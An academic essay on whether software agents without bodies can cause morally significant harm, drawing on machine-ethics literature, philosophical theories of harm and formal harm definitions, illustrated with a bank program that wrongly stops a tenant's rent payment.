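# Whether virtual agents can cause harm, and what follows for machine ethics

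## Virtual agents, robots and machine ethics

A care robot that lifts a patient out of bed can drop her, and she may break a hip. A program that runs the clinic's diary has no physical contact with her, but it can cancel her appointment. Whether that harms her depends on what the appointment was for, how soon somebody notices and when the next slot is free. In both cases, no person decided at that moment that the robot should drop her or that the program should cancel the appointment.

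Machine ethics is the study of whether and how engineers can make machines take moral considerations into account. A common argument for the field is that machines carry out more and more tasks without a human deciding each step and can hurt people in the process, so they should be able to weigh moral considerations. The usual examples are cars, trains and care robots, which are physical objects that move among people. It is less clear whether the argument applies to virtual agents such as the program with the diary, partly because authors use the key terms in different ways.

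### Agents with and without bodies

"Agent" is the hardest of these words to define. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition and trace the disagreement to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science. Companies that build agents also define them differently. OpenAI's definition is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: how far a system perceives and affects its environment, learns, operates without outside guidance, pursues objectives, and stays consistent over time.

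For most engineers' purposes, an agent is a system that selects and carries out actions without step-by-step human control. Philosophers often require more. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma describes agents as intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs qualify, but a tree does not, because growing leaves is not an act on its part. Whether any program could meet that standard is disputed, but the engineering definition is enough to start with.

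*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses "autonomy" for how far an agent acts without human intervention, and "action space" for everything it can reach through its tools, permissions and the systems it can communicate with. The diary program has much more autonomy if no receptionist confirms its changes. Its action space includes only the diary, unless someone has also connected it to the patient's records or the pharmacy.

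A robot is an agent with its own physical body. A virtual agent is software that selects and carries out actions in the same way but has no robot body. Despite the name, a virtual agent runs on physical processors, draws electricity, and changes the physical state of a disk whenever it changes a record. Without a body, it cannot drop, crush or burn anyone itself, so it can injure somebody only through a device that accepts its commands, an institution that relies on its output, or a person who acts on what it has written.

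Some systems are hard to classify as robots or virtual agents. A driverless train is a robot on this definition because its software moves a body, the train itself, although few passengers would call it one. Control software for a power grid is harder to place because it opens and closes real switches, but the grid is hardly a body that moves among people. It seems best to count this software as a virtual agent with far-reaching physical effects, provided that it selects its own actions.

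"Virtual agent" can also mean a character inside a simulated world, such as a computer-controlled opponent in a game. A survey by Zhu and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent summarise, sorts agents by the environment they work in, including code, the web, operating systems and games. The same underlying model could power an agent on the web and a character in a game, but the agent's actions change things like a bank balance or a booking, while the character's change the state of the game, though real people may be playing it. Older literature does not clearly separate the two, or distinguish them from robots. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), an early manifesto for the field, credits the philosopher Peter Danielson with trying to develop "virtuous robots for virtual games", meaning robots with no body outside the game. It is clearer to keep "virtual agent" for software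 that acts on real accounts and networks, and to call the inhabitants of simulated worlds characters.

### The field and the artificial moral agent

The term "machine ethics" is older than most of the work in the field. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who are among the field's sharper critics, trace it to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop in *AI Magazine* in their paper *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). The AAAI, the main American learned society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on the subject in 2005, which led to an edited volume in 2011.

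Allen and colleagues distinguish machine ethics, which concerns what machines themselves do, from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. They also distinguish it from engineering ethics, which aims to make designers aware of the values they build into a product, often without noticing. That is worthwhile, but Allen and colleagues think it has limits. Hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute parts to a modern system, and no single person or group may fully understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. If designers cannot foresee a situation, they cannot decide the right response in advance, so the machine itself needs some way of assessing its options.

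They also distinguish this from ordinary product safety. A robot that short-circuits and starts a fire is as unacceptable as a toaster that does so, and no more to blame. But the fact that a complex automatic system is not to blame does little to protect the people it might hurt. They argue that, to minimise harm, the system must register the possible harmful consequences of its options and choose accordingly, and they do not limit this argument to systems with bodies.

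An artificial moral agent (AMA) would meet the demand. It is a machine built to make moral judgements and act on them without real-time human input. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or can be blamed. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) compares "artificial" here to its use in "artificial sweetener", where it serves as a warning that the product is not sugar. He takes seriously the complaint that calling machines "agents" helps people shed responsibility for their technology, but suspects that the odd phrase may instead make users warier of overestimating the machine.

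*Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan's defence of building artificial moral agents (AMAs), defines an AMA as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgements on its own, and acts on them in complex and novel situations. Formosa and Ryan borrow the underlying criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. A robot that follows a single pre-programmed route is not autonomous in this sense, and neither is one that a person steers by remote control. Having a body therefore does not make something an AMA, and the definition does not require one.

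### Moor's four levels

The philosopher James Moor proposed a scale for how far a machine is involved in ethics, which *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes as almost canonical. His 2009 version for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, has four levels, and there are software examples of the first three.

An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. Moor imagines a program, which he names the "Goodman agent" after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year. The program does useful work until the end of 1999. From 2000, it treats new dates as earlier than old ones, and its effects become bad even though nobody has changed its code.

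An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually of safety or security, built into its design. The software in a cash machine checks that funds are available, pays out the correct amount and often limits daily withdrawals. It behaves as an honest bank clerk would, but it contains no representation of honesty. Moor allows that vices can also be built in, and his example is the spam zombie, a computer that a virus has configured to send junk mail to large numbers of people.

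An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". The standard software example is MedEthEx, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that advises on dilemmas in medical ethics. Formosa and Ryan mention the case of a doctor who must weigh a patient's privacy against a duty of care. MedEthEx is an example of explicit moral reasoning in a program without a body, but it is a weaker example of an agent, because it only gives advice and a person decides whether to act on it.

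A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human, and he leaves open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. There is no software example, though a conscious program with free will would qualify if one is possible.

The diary program could be at any of the first three levels, depending on how its makers build it, and it doesn't need a physical body for any of them. If it cancels an appointment that somebody needed, it is an ethical impact agent. If the makers add a rule that it may never cancel a dialysis session, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. To reach the explicit level, it would have to represent something like the patient's need, compare it with the claims of other patients who want the slot, and act on the result.

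The scale has weak points. Formosa and Ryan observe that a kettle counts as an ethical impact agent because it can burn your hand, though it makes little sense to call a kettle an agent, so they reserve the term AMA for the explicit and full levels. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier statement of the same scheme, concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* reports an objection from A. F. Beavers, who rejects the whole scale as anthropocentric and would call anything that does the right thing a moral agent, however it comes to do so.

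Writers also disagree about where present systems stand. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, places most current applications at the implicit level and regards explicit agents as largely a research programme. Formosa and Ryan think someone could already build a crude explicit agent, such as a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, when a crash is unavoidable, swerves towards the smaller number because a utilitarian rule requires it. These views differ less than they seem to, because Moor's explicit agent adjusts general principles to many kinds of situation and resolves conflicts between them, and a car with one rule for one emergency does very little of either.

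Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines* together, prefer to place machines on two continuous scales rather than a ladder, one for autonomy and the other for sensitivity to ethically relevant facts. In what Allen calls operational morality, the designers and programmers largely decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, which works where the environment is closed and the options are few. In functional morality, the machine has some capacity for moral reasoning of its own, which it needs when the environment is open and designers can't list every case. The diary program's environment is closed as long as it only moves entries between fixed slots. If it also reads patients' free-text messages and acts on them, its environment becomes wide open, even though it still has no body.

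### Where authors draw the boundary

Most of the founding literature explicitly includes software. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach explains that he and Allen coined "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and virtual agents "roaming within computer networks". Moor extends the word "robot" to cover software agents as well as hardware agents. Formosa and Ryan use "bot" for AMAs with or without bodies, and list software agents, advisors and conversation bots among those without.

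More narrowly, van Wynsberghe and Robbins define artificial moral agents (AMAs) as robots capable of moral reasoning without direct real-time input from a human user, and the philosopher Derek Leben restricts his own argument to embodied machines. However, van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the word "robot" broadly. Their list of things robots do well starts with chess and includes image classification. Later examples include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and links a caller's breathing and speech patterns to the risk of a heart attack. All of these are software. They also cite sales figures for service robots and discuss hospital machines that lift and bathe patients. Since "robot" in their article sometimes means a machine with a body and sometimes any automated system, the main restriction in their definition is the requirement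 of moral reasoning.

Defining AMAs as robots, or counting software as a kind of robot, does not settle whether software can cause harm. Showing that it can requires examples, and the authors who include software are uneven in providing them. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argue from the ethical ramifications of what machines do and will soon do, and immediately turn to a South Korean campaign for a robot in every home by 2010. Wallach opens with a runaway train and a robot nurse, but later names power grids, financial networks and weapons systems as the most likely sources, at the time, of harm to a number of people.

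Allen and colleagues give the examples closest to the diary program. They claim that software agents already routinely violate ethical standards, for instance when a search engine collects legally private data without the user's knowledge. They also describe how a credit card company's computer blocked Allen's card after he had driven from Texas to California, because it flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. A human employee lifted the block when he telephoned. They concede that a refused tank of fuel is typically no great moral matter, but then ask how we would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. This quick return to physical harm leaves open whether the blocked card was a small harm or merely a nuisance.

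The question has become more practical since then. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes browser agents that retrieve records and submit changes, and service agents that can modify a booking, without a user approving every step. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) presents an agent for scientific computing that edits files in the user's own directories without approval but needs approval to write elsewhere or submit a job. *GenericAgent* (2026) presents an agent that chooses its own tasks once the user has been away for half an hour, but is not allowed to make payments, publish externally or make destructive changes to the system.

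Restrictions such as barring an agent from making payments suggest that developers already expect software without a body to be able to do damage. But damage to a file or a budget is not in itself harm to a person. This leaves open whether virtual agents can cause harm that matters morally and, if they can, whether an argument illustrated mostly with examples of trains and nurses also applies to them.

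## What harm is, and whether it has to be physical

Suppose a bank uses a program to screen outgoing payments, and the program wrongly stops a tenant's 900-dollar rent payment. The landlord gets his money a week late and charges her a 60-dollar late fee. The tenant is physically unhurt, but most people would still say that the mistake harmed her a little. Some philosophical accounts of harm rule out that judgement, and those that support it differ on how large the harm was.

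### Interests, comparisons and bad states

Legal philosophers usually explain harm through interests. On the analysis that Feinberg calls orthodox in *Harm and Self-Interest*, a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose depending on how it fares, and somebody harms him by blocking or thwarting that interest. Feinberg separates welfare interests, such as health and financial sufficiency, which people need whatever else they want, from ulterior interests, such as raising a family or producing a book. Merely wanting something does not create an interest. A football fan with no bet on the match may long for his team to win, but a defeat does not harm him because he has no stake in the result.

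Feinberg reserves the word "invade" for what people do. An earthquake that ruins a farmer harms him in the ordinary sense but not in the usual legal one. If a program causes someone a loss, the loss is the same whether the program is more like a person or an earthquake.

The comparative account defines harm by comparing how well off someone is with how well off she would have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this formally as the claim that an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. That world is how things would have gone without the event, with as little else changed as possible. A temporal version compares how well off she is with how well off she was before the event. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the temporal version but admits that philosophers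 seldom take it seriously.

An account of harm can combine interests with comparisons. Rabenberg notes in *Harm* that Feinberg himself went on to defend an influential counterfactual view. Interests then identify what a person can lose, and the comparison determines how much of it she has lost.

Other philosophers drop the comparison and hold that to harm someone is to put her in a bad state. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, quote Elizabeth Harman's list of such states: pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, instead defines harm by its relation to the will. In a passage Rabenberg quotes, a harm is a condition "sufficiently antithetical or foreign to one" to conflict substantially with one's will or open a severe gulf between the condition and one's will. Pain is an obvious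 example because a person feels it against her will.

Harman's view is also a causal account. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, state the general form of such accounts as follows: an event harms someone if and only if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for her. Causal accounts differ over what makes a state a harm. Some require the state to be bad in itself, while others require only that the person would have been better off without it, which reintroduces the comparison. The philosopher Thomas Bontly makes both the causation and the harm contrastive. On his version, an event harms someone if it, rather than some alternative event, causes one state rather than another, and she is worse off in the first state than in the second.

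### Pre-emption, failure to benefit and risk

In cases of pre-emption, one cause produces a loss that a second cause was about to produce anyway. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so the heart attack left him no worse off. The counterfactual version of the comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

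The temporal version correctly counts Batman's death as a harm, because he was alive before it and dead after. It does badly when somebody blocks a rescue. Shiffrin imagines that a man called Harry is about to help her, and another person keeps stopping him. The interference looks like a harm, though she is no worse off than she was before.

On accounts that define harm in terms of bad states, the heart attack harmed Batman because it caused his death, which is bad whatever the cannonball would have done. Shiffrin thinks that killing an innocent person is harmful and wrong even if somebody else would have killed her immediately. Defenders of the comparative account often adopt a suggestion that Derek Parfit made and Neil Feit developed, which *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) describes as a popular strategy. They attribute the harm to the smallest group of events without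 which the person would have been better off. The heart attack and the cannonball then harm Batman together, though neither does so alone. The drawback is that the cannonball counts as part of what harmed Batman even though he was already dead when it hit him.

The comparative account has the opposite problem with failures to benefit, where it finds too much harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual version Batman has harmed him, though he has only failed to be generous. The temporal version avoids this result, and so do Harman's and Shiffrin's accounts, since having no golf clubs is hardly a bad state. Feinberg's account can also avoid it if Robin merely wanted the clubs and had no stake in getting them.

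The remaining difficult case is a risk that never materialises. A doctor gives a patient a drug that had a one in five chance of killing her, and she recovers fully without learning of the danger. She is not worse off, she is in no bad state, and nothing has clashed with her will. It seems better to say that the doctor acted badly without harming her, and to treat the risk as a separate quantity. One could argue that the doctor did harm her by invading her interest in not running the risk, but people impose small risks on one another whenever they drive, and if each of those is a harm, the word no longer distinguishes much. Richens and colleagues separate risk from harm by calculating the expected harm before an action and the harm it did once the outcome is known.

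### Bradley's argument against the concept

Bradley concludes from cases like these that philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. *Harm* (de Villiers-Botha, 2018) reports that he considers the comparative account the most plausible one available, but believes that the problems of failure to benefit and pre-emption refute it. No rival account has won wide acceptance either. Beckers and colleagues quote him as calling harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced by "more well-behaved notions."

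Beckers and colleagues answer that pre-emption is really a problem about causation. David Lewis used the same kind of example to show that one event can cause another even when the second would have happened anyway, and philosophers responded by improving their definitions of causation rather than abandoning the concept. A concept that replaced harm would also have to handle such cases. Ethicists who spoke only of making people worse off, for example, would still have to explain how the heart attack affected Batman.

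This reply is weaker on failure to benefit. To distinguish it from harm, one needs a baseline, a view of what the person could expect or was entitled to. People disagree about baselines, but they can at least state which one they are using and why. Others reject Bradley's conclusion for different reasons. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* calls his scepticism ill-founded, given the analysis it proposes, while *Harm as negative prudential value* argues that philosophers gave up before properly exploring the non-comparative approach.

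The comparative account is still influential despite the debate over it. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a new paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, still describes counterfactual accounts as dominant. Wingårdh criticizes these accounts but thinks objections from special cases have limited force.

### Two definitions made with machines in mind

A program meant to avoid harm needs a definition of harm it can compute. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a program that compares only recovery rates cannot distinguish them. Doctors would prefer treatment 1, because nobody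 who dies after receiving it would have lived without it.

To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action, which here is giving no treatment. Their definition of the harm that an action did, given its outcome, is:

harm = the sum, over each outcome the default might have produced, of (the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened) × max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

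Because of the "max", only cases in which the person would have done better under the default add to the harm. Cases in which she would have done worse go into a separate sum for benefit. The expected harm, calculated before acting, is the average harm over the action's possible outcomes.

With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 harms patients who would have recovered untreated (probability 0.5) but are allergic to it (probability 0.2), so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, the amount by which each treatment raises the survival rate above 50%. A program that maximises expected utility therefore ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues make it choose treatment 1 by giving harm extra weight.

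They also prove that a program cannot in general learn to avoid harm from outcomes alone. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any objective that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome, some change in the environment would make a program pursuing that objective cause needless harm, even if engineers retrained it in the new environment. The proof assumes their definition of harm, so somebody who rejects the comparative account need not accept the conclusion.

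Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. A default utility is a level of well-being that serves as the standard for the case. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: her actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- H2: there is an alternative action such that what was done, rather than the alternative, caused her actual outcome rather than a better one.

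A third condition, H3, makes the harm strict. Her actual outcome must be no better than the one the alternative would really have produced.

To decide what "caused" means in H2, Beckers and colleagues change the action while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were. In Batman's case, they remove the heart attack and hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead when it struck. Under those conditions he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The golf clubs case does not meet H1, because nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect the clubs, so the default is that he gets none. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every past season, the default would change, and keeping them would harm Robin. For the same reason, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States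 but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

H3 covers cases where the alternative would have been worse. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, it harmed Bob but not strictly, because carrying on would have injured him more severely. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, the harm is strict. Under this definition, the dispute is about which options the car had, though the definition does not settle who is right.

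Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a default action can never be harmful, so a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction has done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that one can compare the drug with no treatment even when the guidelines recommend the drug. That seems right, although it gives whoever picks the comparison a lot of discretion over what counts as harm.

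Richens and colleagues respond with the case of an officer who could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer makes the attempt, and a second will shoot the soldier if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by H1 and H2 the officer harmed him. But the soldier would in fact have died either way, and it is more natural to say that the officer did not harm him. Holding facts fixed gives the right answer about Batman but a doubtful one here.

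### The stopped payment

The tenant's case is one of pre-emption if a clerk was ready to make the same mistake. Suppose a clerk screened payments before the bank installed the program, and would have wrongly stopped this one with probability 0.3. The 900 dollars are not a loss on any of these accounts of harm, since the tenant owed the rent and has paid it. Her loss is the 60-dollar fee she was charged under the landlord's rule about late rent.

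| Account | Did stopping the payment harm her? | Does the clerk matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Setback to interests (Feinberg) | Yes, if she has a stake in the 60 dollars | Not unless one adds a counterfactual test |
| Comparative (Hanna), if the program would otherwise have let the payment through | Yes, by 60 dollars | No |
| Comparative, if the clerk would otherwise have decided | By 60 dollars with probability 0.7, not at all with probability 0.3 | Yes |
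| Bad bodily or mental state (Harman) | Only if it caused her discomfort, such as worry | No |
| Clash with the will (Shiffrin) | Only if the loss left her in circumstances alien to her | No |
| Default action (Richens and colleagues) | By 60 dollars if the default is to let the payment through, 42 if it is to ask the clerk | Only with the clerk as default |
| Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) | Yes, and strictly, if the default is rent paid with no fee | No |

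The figure of 42 dollars is an average, 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0, that reflects uncertainty about the clerk. The tenant was either 60 dollars worse off than she would have been with him or no worse off.

The definition of Beckers and colleagues allows us to hold fixed the fact that the clerk did not stop the payment, even if he would have. If the program had not made its mistake and the clerk had still done nothing, the tenant would have paid no fee, so H1 and H2 both hold. H3 also holds, because her actual outcome is no better than the one she would have had with the clerk. Their sequel, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the amount of harm. According to Richens and colleagues, this amount is the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the best alternative, whichever is lower, which here is 60 dollars.

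The bank might object that it is fairer to judge the program against the clerk's record. Under the clerk, the tenant would lose 0.3 × 60 = 18 dollars on average. If that is the default, the harm is again 60 − 18 = 42 dollars. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a patient who died after a hospital's software missed an operable tumour. His family points out that a human would probably have found it, but the hospital wants to compare his death only with what could have happened under its policy of using the software. The tenant can fairly reply to the bank that she was entitled to have her payment go through, whoever screened it. The clerk's error rate is relevant to whether the bank was right to install the program, but it doesn't reduce her fee.

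Two variations show where the definitions fit less well. In the first, the landlord waives half of all late fees at random and happens to waive this one. When the program stopped the payment, the expected harm was 30 dollars compared with letting it through, but the actual harm was zero. In the second, he charges the fee and a charity that hears of it gives her 60 dollars. Her balance is back at the default, so H1 fails and the program counts as not having harmed her. Richens and colleagues make this objection with an example in which a thief hacks a man's credit card and a colleague replaces the money out of pity. One version of their own definition follows only selected causal routes, so it can record a harm of 60 dollars and a separate benefit of 60, which is closer to how people ordinarily talk about refunds and gifts.

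### Money, privacy, reputation and mental health

None of these accounts makes bodily injury a condition of harm. Harman's comes closest, because her baseline is a "healthy bodily state", though her list includes mental discomfort but not loss of money. Shiffrin objects that many harms do not affect health, and that Harman's baseline does not correctly explain why rape is harmful. A theory that leaves these harms out, or explains them only by their effects on the body, wrongly treats one important class of harms as if it included them all.

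Money is the easiest case for the comparative account. In one example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice has invested 80 dollars and asks a software assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to twenty, make a trade that is certain to add 10 dollars, or cancel the investment. If she would otherwise have lost 100 dollars and the assistant multiplies her stake by twenty, she loses 2,000. Richens and colleagues count the extra loss as harm caused by the assistant, and their calculation does not involve Alice's body.

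Accounts that require harm to leave somebody in a bad state have more trouble with financial losses. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich and so not in a bad state. Shiffrin thinks that a severe loss can be a harm when it puts somebody in circumstances foreign to her expectations and her conception of herself, but that many smaller losses are not harms. On this view, a late fee might harm a tenant who then cannot buy food but only annoy a tenant with savings. This intuition has some merit, but the two cases seem better described as a large harm and a small one.

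Privacy is a harder case because the victim may never find out. Suppose a program copies a patient's file to a stranger. If the stranger tells her employer, who dismisses her, she is worse off on any comparative view. If he reads the file and does nothing, the result depends on whether her well-being can suffer without her experience changing. According to The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a classical utilitarian thinks it cannot. On Feinberg's analysis it can, if she has a stake in who knows about her illness. Reputation works similarly. A landlord may turn somebody down because of a false entry on his credit record, and he is worse off from that moment even if he never learns the reason.

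Philosophers also disagree about mental suffering. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose view Shiffrin discusses, separates distress that depends on a belief, such as grief, anger or disappointment, from distress that does not, such as nausea. She thinks belief-based distress gives nobody a claim against the person who caused it. Shiffrin treats grief as a harm, but denies that this is a standing reason not to tell people that somebody has died. Gregory Keating, a legal scholar she cites, would count some emotional distress as harm, at least for legal purposes. Whichever of them is right, a depressive illness differs from a passing upset because it can stop somebody from working, sleeping or looking after a child. It sets back the person's welfare interests much as a physical illness would.

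### Offence and wronging

If distress can be harm, the concept could easily expand to include everything people dislike. If harm were simply an unfulfilled desire, then, as the Victorian Web points out, a religious person who wants his neighbours to behave differently in private would be harmed whenever they carried on as they were. Feinberg's requirement of a stake prevents this, because people are often disappointed or frustrated without losing anything except the outcome they wanted. A long campaign of abuse that made somebody ill would meet this requirement, but a chatbot's crude joke would usually cause only offence.

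Wronging someone also differs from harming her, because it concerns what others owe her rather than how she fares. If a program reads a woman's private messages without permission and deletes its copy before anybody sees it, she may be no worse off, but somebody has plausibly violated her right to privacy. Harm without wronging is at least as common. A new shop may take an old one's customers by selling better bread, and a surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life has, in Shiffrin's view, inflicted a justified harm. Feinberg argues in *Harm to Others* (1984) and related essays that harm, in the sense that matters to the criminal law, requires both a setback to an interest and a violation of a right.

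The tenant's 60-dollar loss is a harm whether or not anybody was at fault. But the bank could have wronged her without harming her, for example by using software to handle her account after promising not to, even if the payment had gone through on time.

### Whether physical harm should come first

Since non-physical harm is real, the examples of trains and care robots can't be special merely because they involve harm. One reason to still rank physical harm first is its severity. Death takes away every other good, and serious injury damages the health on which most of a person's plans depend. A loss of money seldom does either. Shiffrin considers a billionaire who breaks a leg. His wealth may keep him far above any minimum level of well-being, but the broken leg still harms him, because financial gain does not compensate for physical harm.

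Physical needs also give people a claim to others' help that many preferences do not. T. M. Scanlon imagines people who would sacrifice their health to build a religious monument. Donors may reasonably offer them food but decline to pay for the monument, even though the recipients would prefer the monument. If donors may put bodily needs first, engineers presumably may too when deciding which failures to prevent first.

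Another reason is that physical harm often can't be undone. The bank can return 60 dollars with interest and an apology, but death is permanent and many injuries never heal completely. When a mistake can be undone, the people in charge also have time to notice it, which is valuable when the system making the mistake is new. Finally, physical harm is often easy to prove. An X-ray shows a fracture, while a person who says she lost a job because of a false rumour has to show what the employer would otherwise have done.

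These reasons support ranking typical physical harms above typical non-physical ones, but not every physical harm above every non-physical one. A bruise is physical and matters less than the loss of somebody's life savings. Some non-physical harms are also beyond repair. Nobody can make a stranger forget a medical file, and a refund that arrives after an eviction does not give the tenant her home back. Some non-physical harms are also easier to prove than some physical ones. The tenant's late fee is on her bank statement, whereas back pain is notoriously difficult to verify. In any case, difficulty of proof is a reason for courts to be careful, but it does not change how much the victim has lost.

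The number of people harmed complicates the ranking further, because one mistake in a program can affect everybody who uses it. If the bank's program stops the rent payments of 100,000 tenants, the late fees come to 6 million dollars. Beckers and colleagues doubt that we should always add up individual harms, weighted by their probability, so the fees together aren't necessarily worse than one broken hip. But some of those tenants will have no money to spare, and the fee may mean they go without food or medicine.

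## Whether a program can be the one that does harm

The bank's program stopped the tenant's rent payment, and she lost 60 dollars. Somebody might agree that the loss was a harm but deny that the program harmed her. Engineers wrote the screening software, a manager decided to install it, and the program only did what their decisions led it to do. On this view, the people who build and use programs do the harm, not the programs themselves.

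Whether this is right depends on what "the program harmed her" means. It could mean that the program was a cause of her loss: roughly, that the loss would not have happened without it, allowing for cases of pre-emption. It could mean that the program selected the action that led to the loss, in that other actions were available and its own processing of information about the case settled which one it took. Or it could mean that the program is to blame, in that it deserves criticism or punishment for the loss.

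Suppose a storm brings down the bank's data line and makes the rent arrive late. The storm caused the tenant's fee, but it had no options and processed no information about her, and nobody would blame it. A faulty kettle that scalds her also causes harm without selecting anything, but people made the kettle, so somebody may be to blame, such as a manufacturer who left out a cheap safety part. The payment program was a cause of the loss and also selected the action. It compared the payee, the amount and her past payments, and it stopped the payment when it could have let it through or passed it to a clerk. A careless clerk who stopped the payment would also be a cause of the loss and would have selected the action. The clerk would deserve some blame, but few people would blame the program in the same way.

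Selection comes in degrees. Formosa and Ryan mention a kettle with a circuit-breaker that turns it off if it draws too much current. A single measurement determines whether the kettle stays on, and its designer decided in advance how it would respond to every possible current, so it selects only to a very small degree. The bank's program selects more than the kettle does, because nobody at the bank decided in advance what it would do with this tenant's 900 dollars.

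The engineers' work, the manager's decision and the program's output were all necessary for the fee, so the program is still one of its causes even if the manager is to blame. The objection is persuasive mainly because it treats harm as having a single author. Philosophers traditionally divide evils into moral evil, which human agency produces, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argue that autonomous agents in cyberspace have produced a new class of hybrid examples. The stopped payment seems to be one of them, because it came from something people made for a purpose, but nobody intended it.

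### Agency without a mind

The best-known case for treating software as a moral agent comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They propose three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

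A system meets or fails these criteria only at a given "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer takes into account. Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961, shows why the level matters. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that led to the defeat. The operator doubles the beads that Menace played after a tie and quadruples them after a win. Over many games, Menace stops losing.

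An observer who watches Menace play one game sees a player that responds to its opponent and makes moves of its own but does not learn. Over a whole tournament, the observer sees it learn, so at that level Menace is an agent. If the observer opens the boxes and counts the beads, he sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing them, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

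This may seem to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. If the purpose is to prevent harm, the level should match what the people in charge can predict. The bank's engineers may have all the program's code and still be unable to tell what it will do with a particular payment without running it.

Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents that look after a patient, make decisions based on new information, and revise their procedures after successes and failures. One agent is a human being and the other is a program. One kills the patient and the other cures her, but an observer given only this description cannot tell which is the human. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if the human is a moral agent, so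 is the program, even if it lacks free will, mental states or responsibility.

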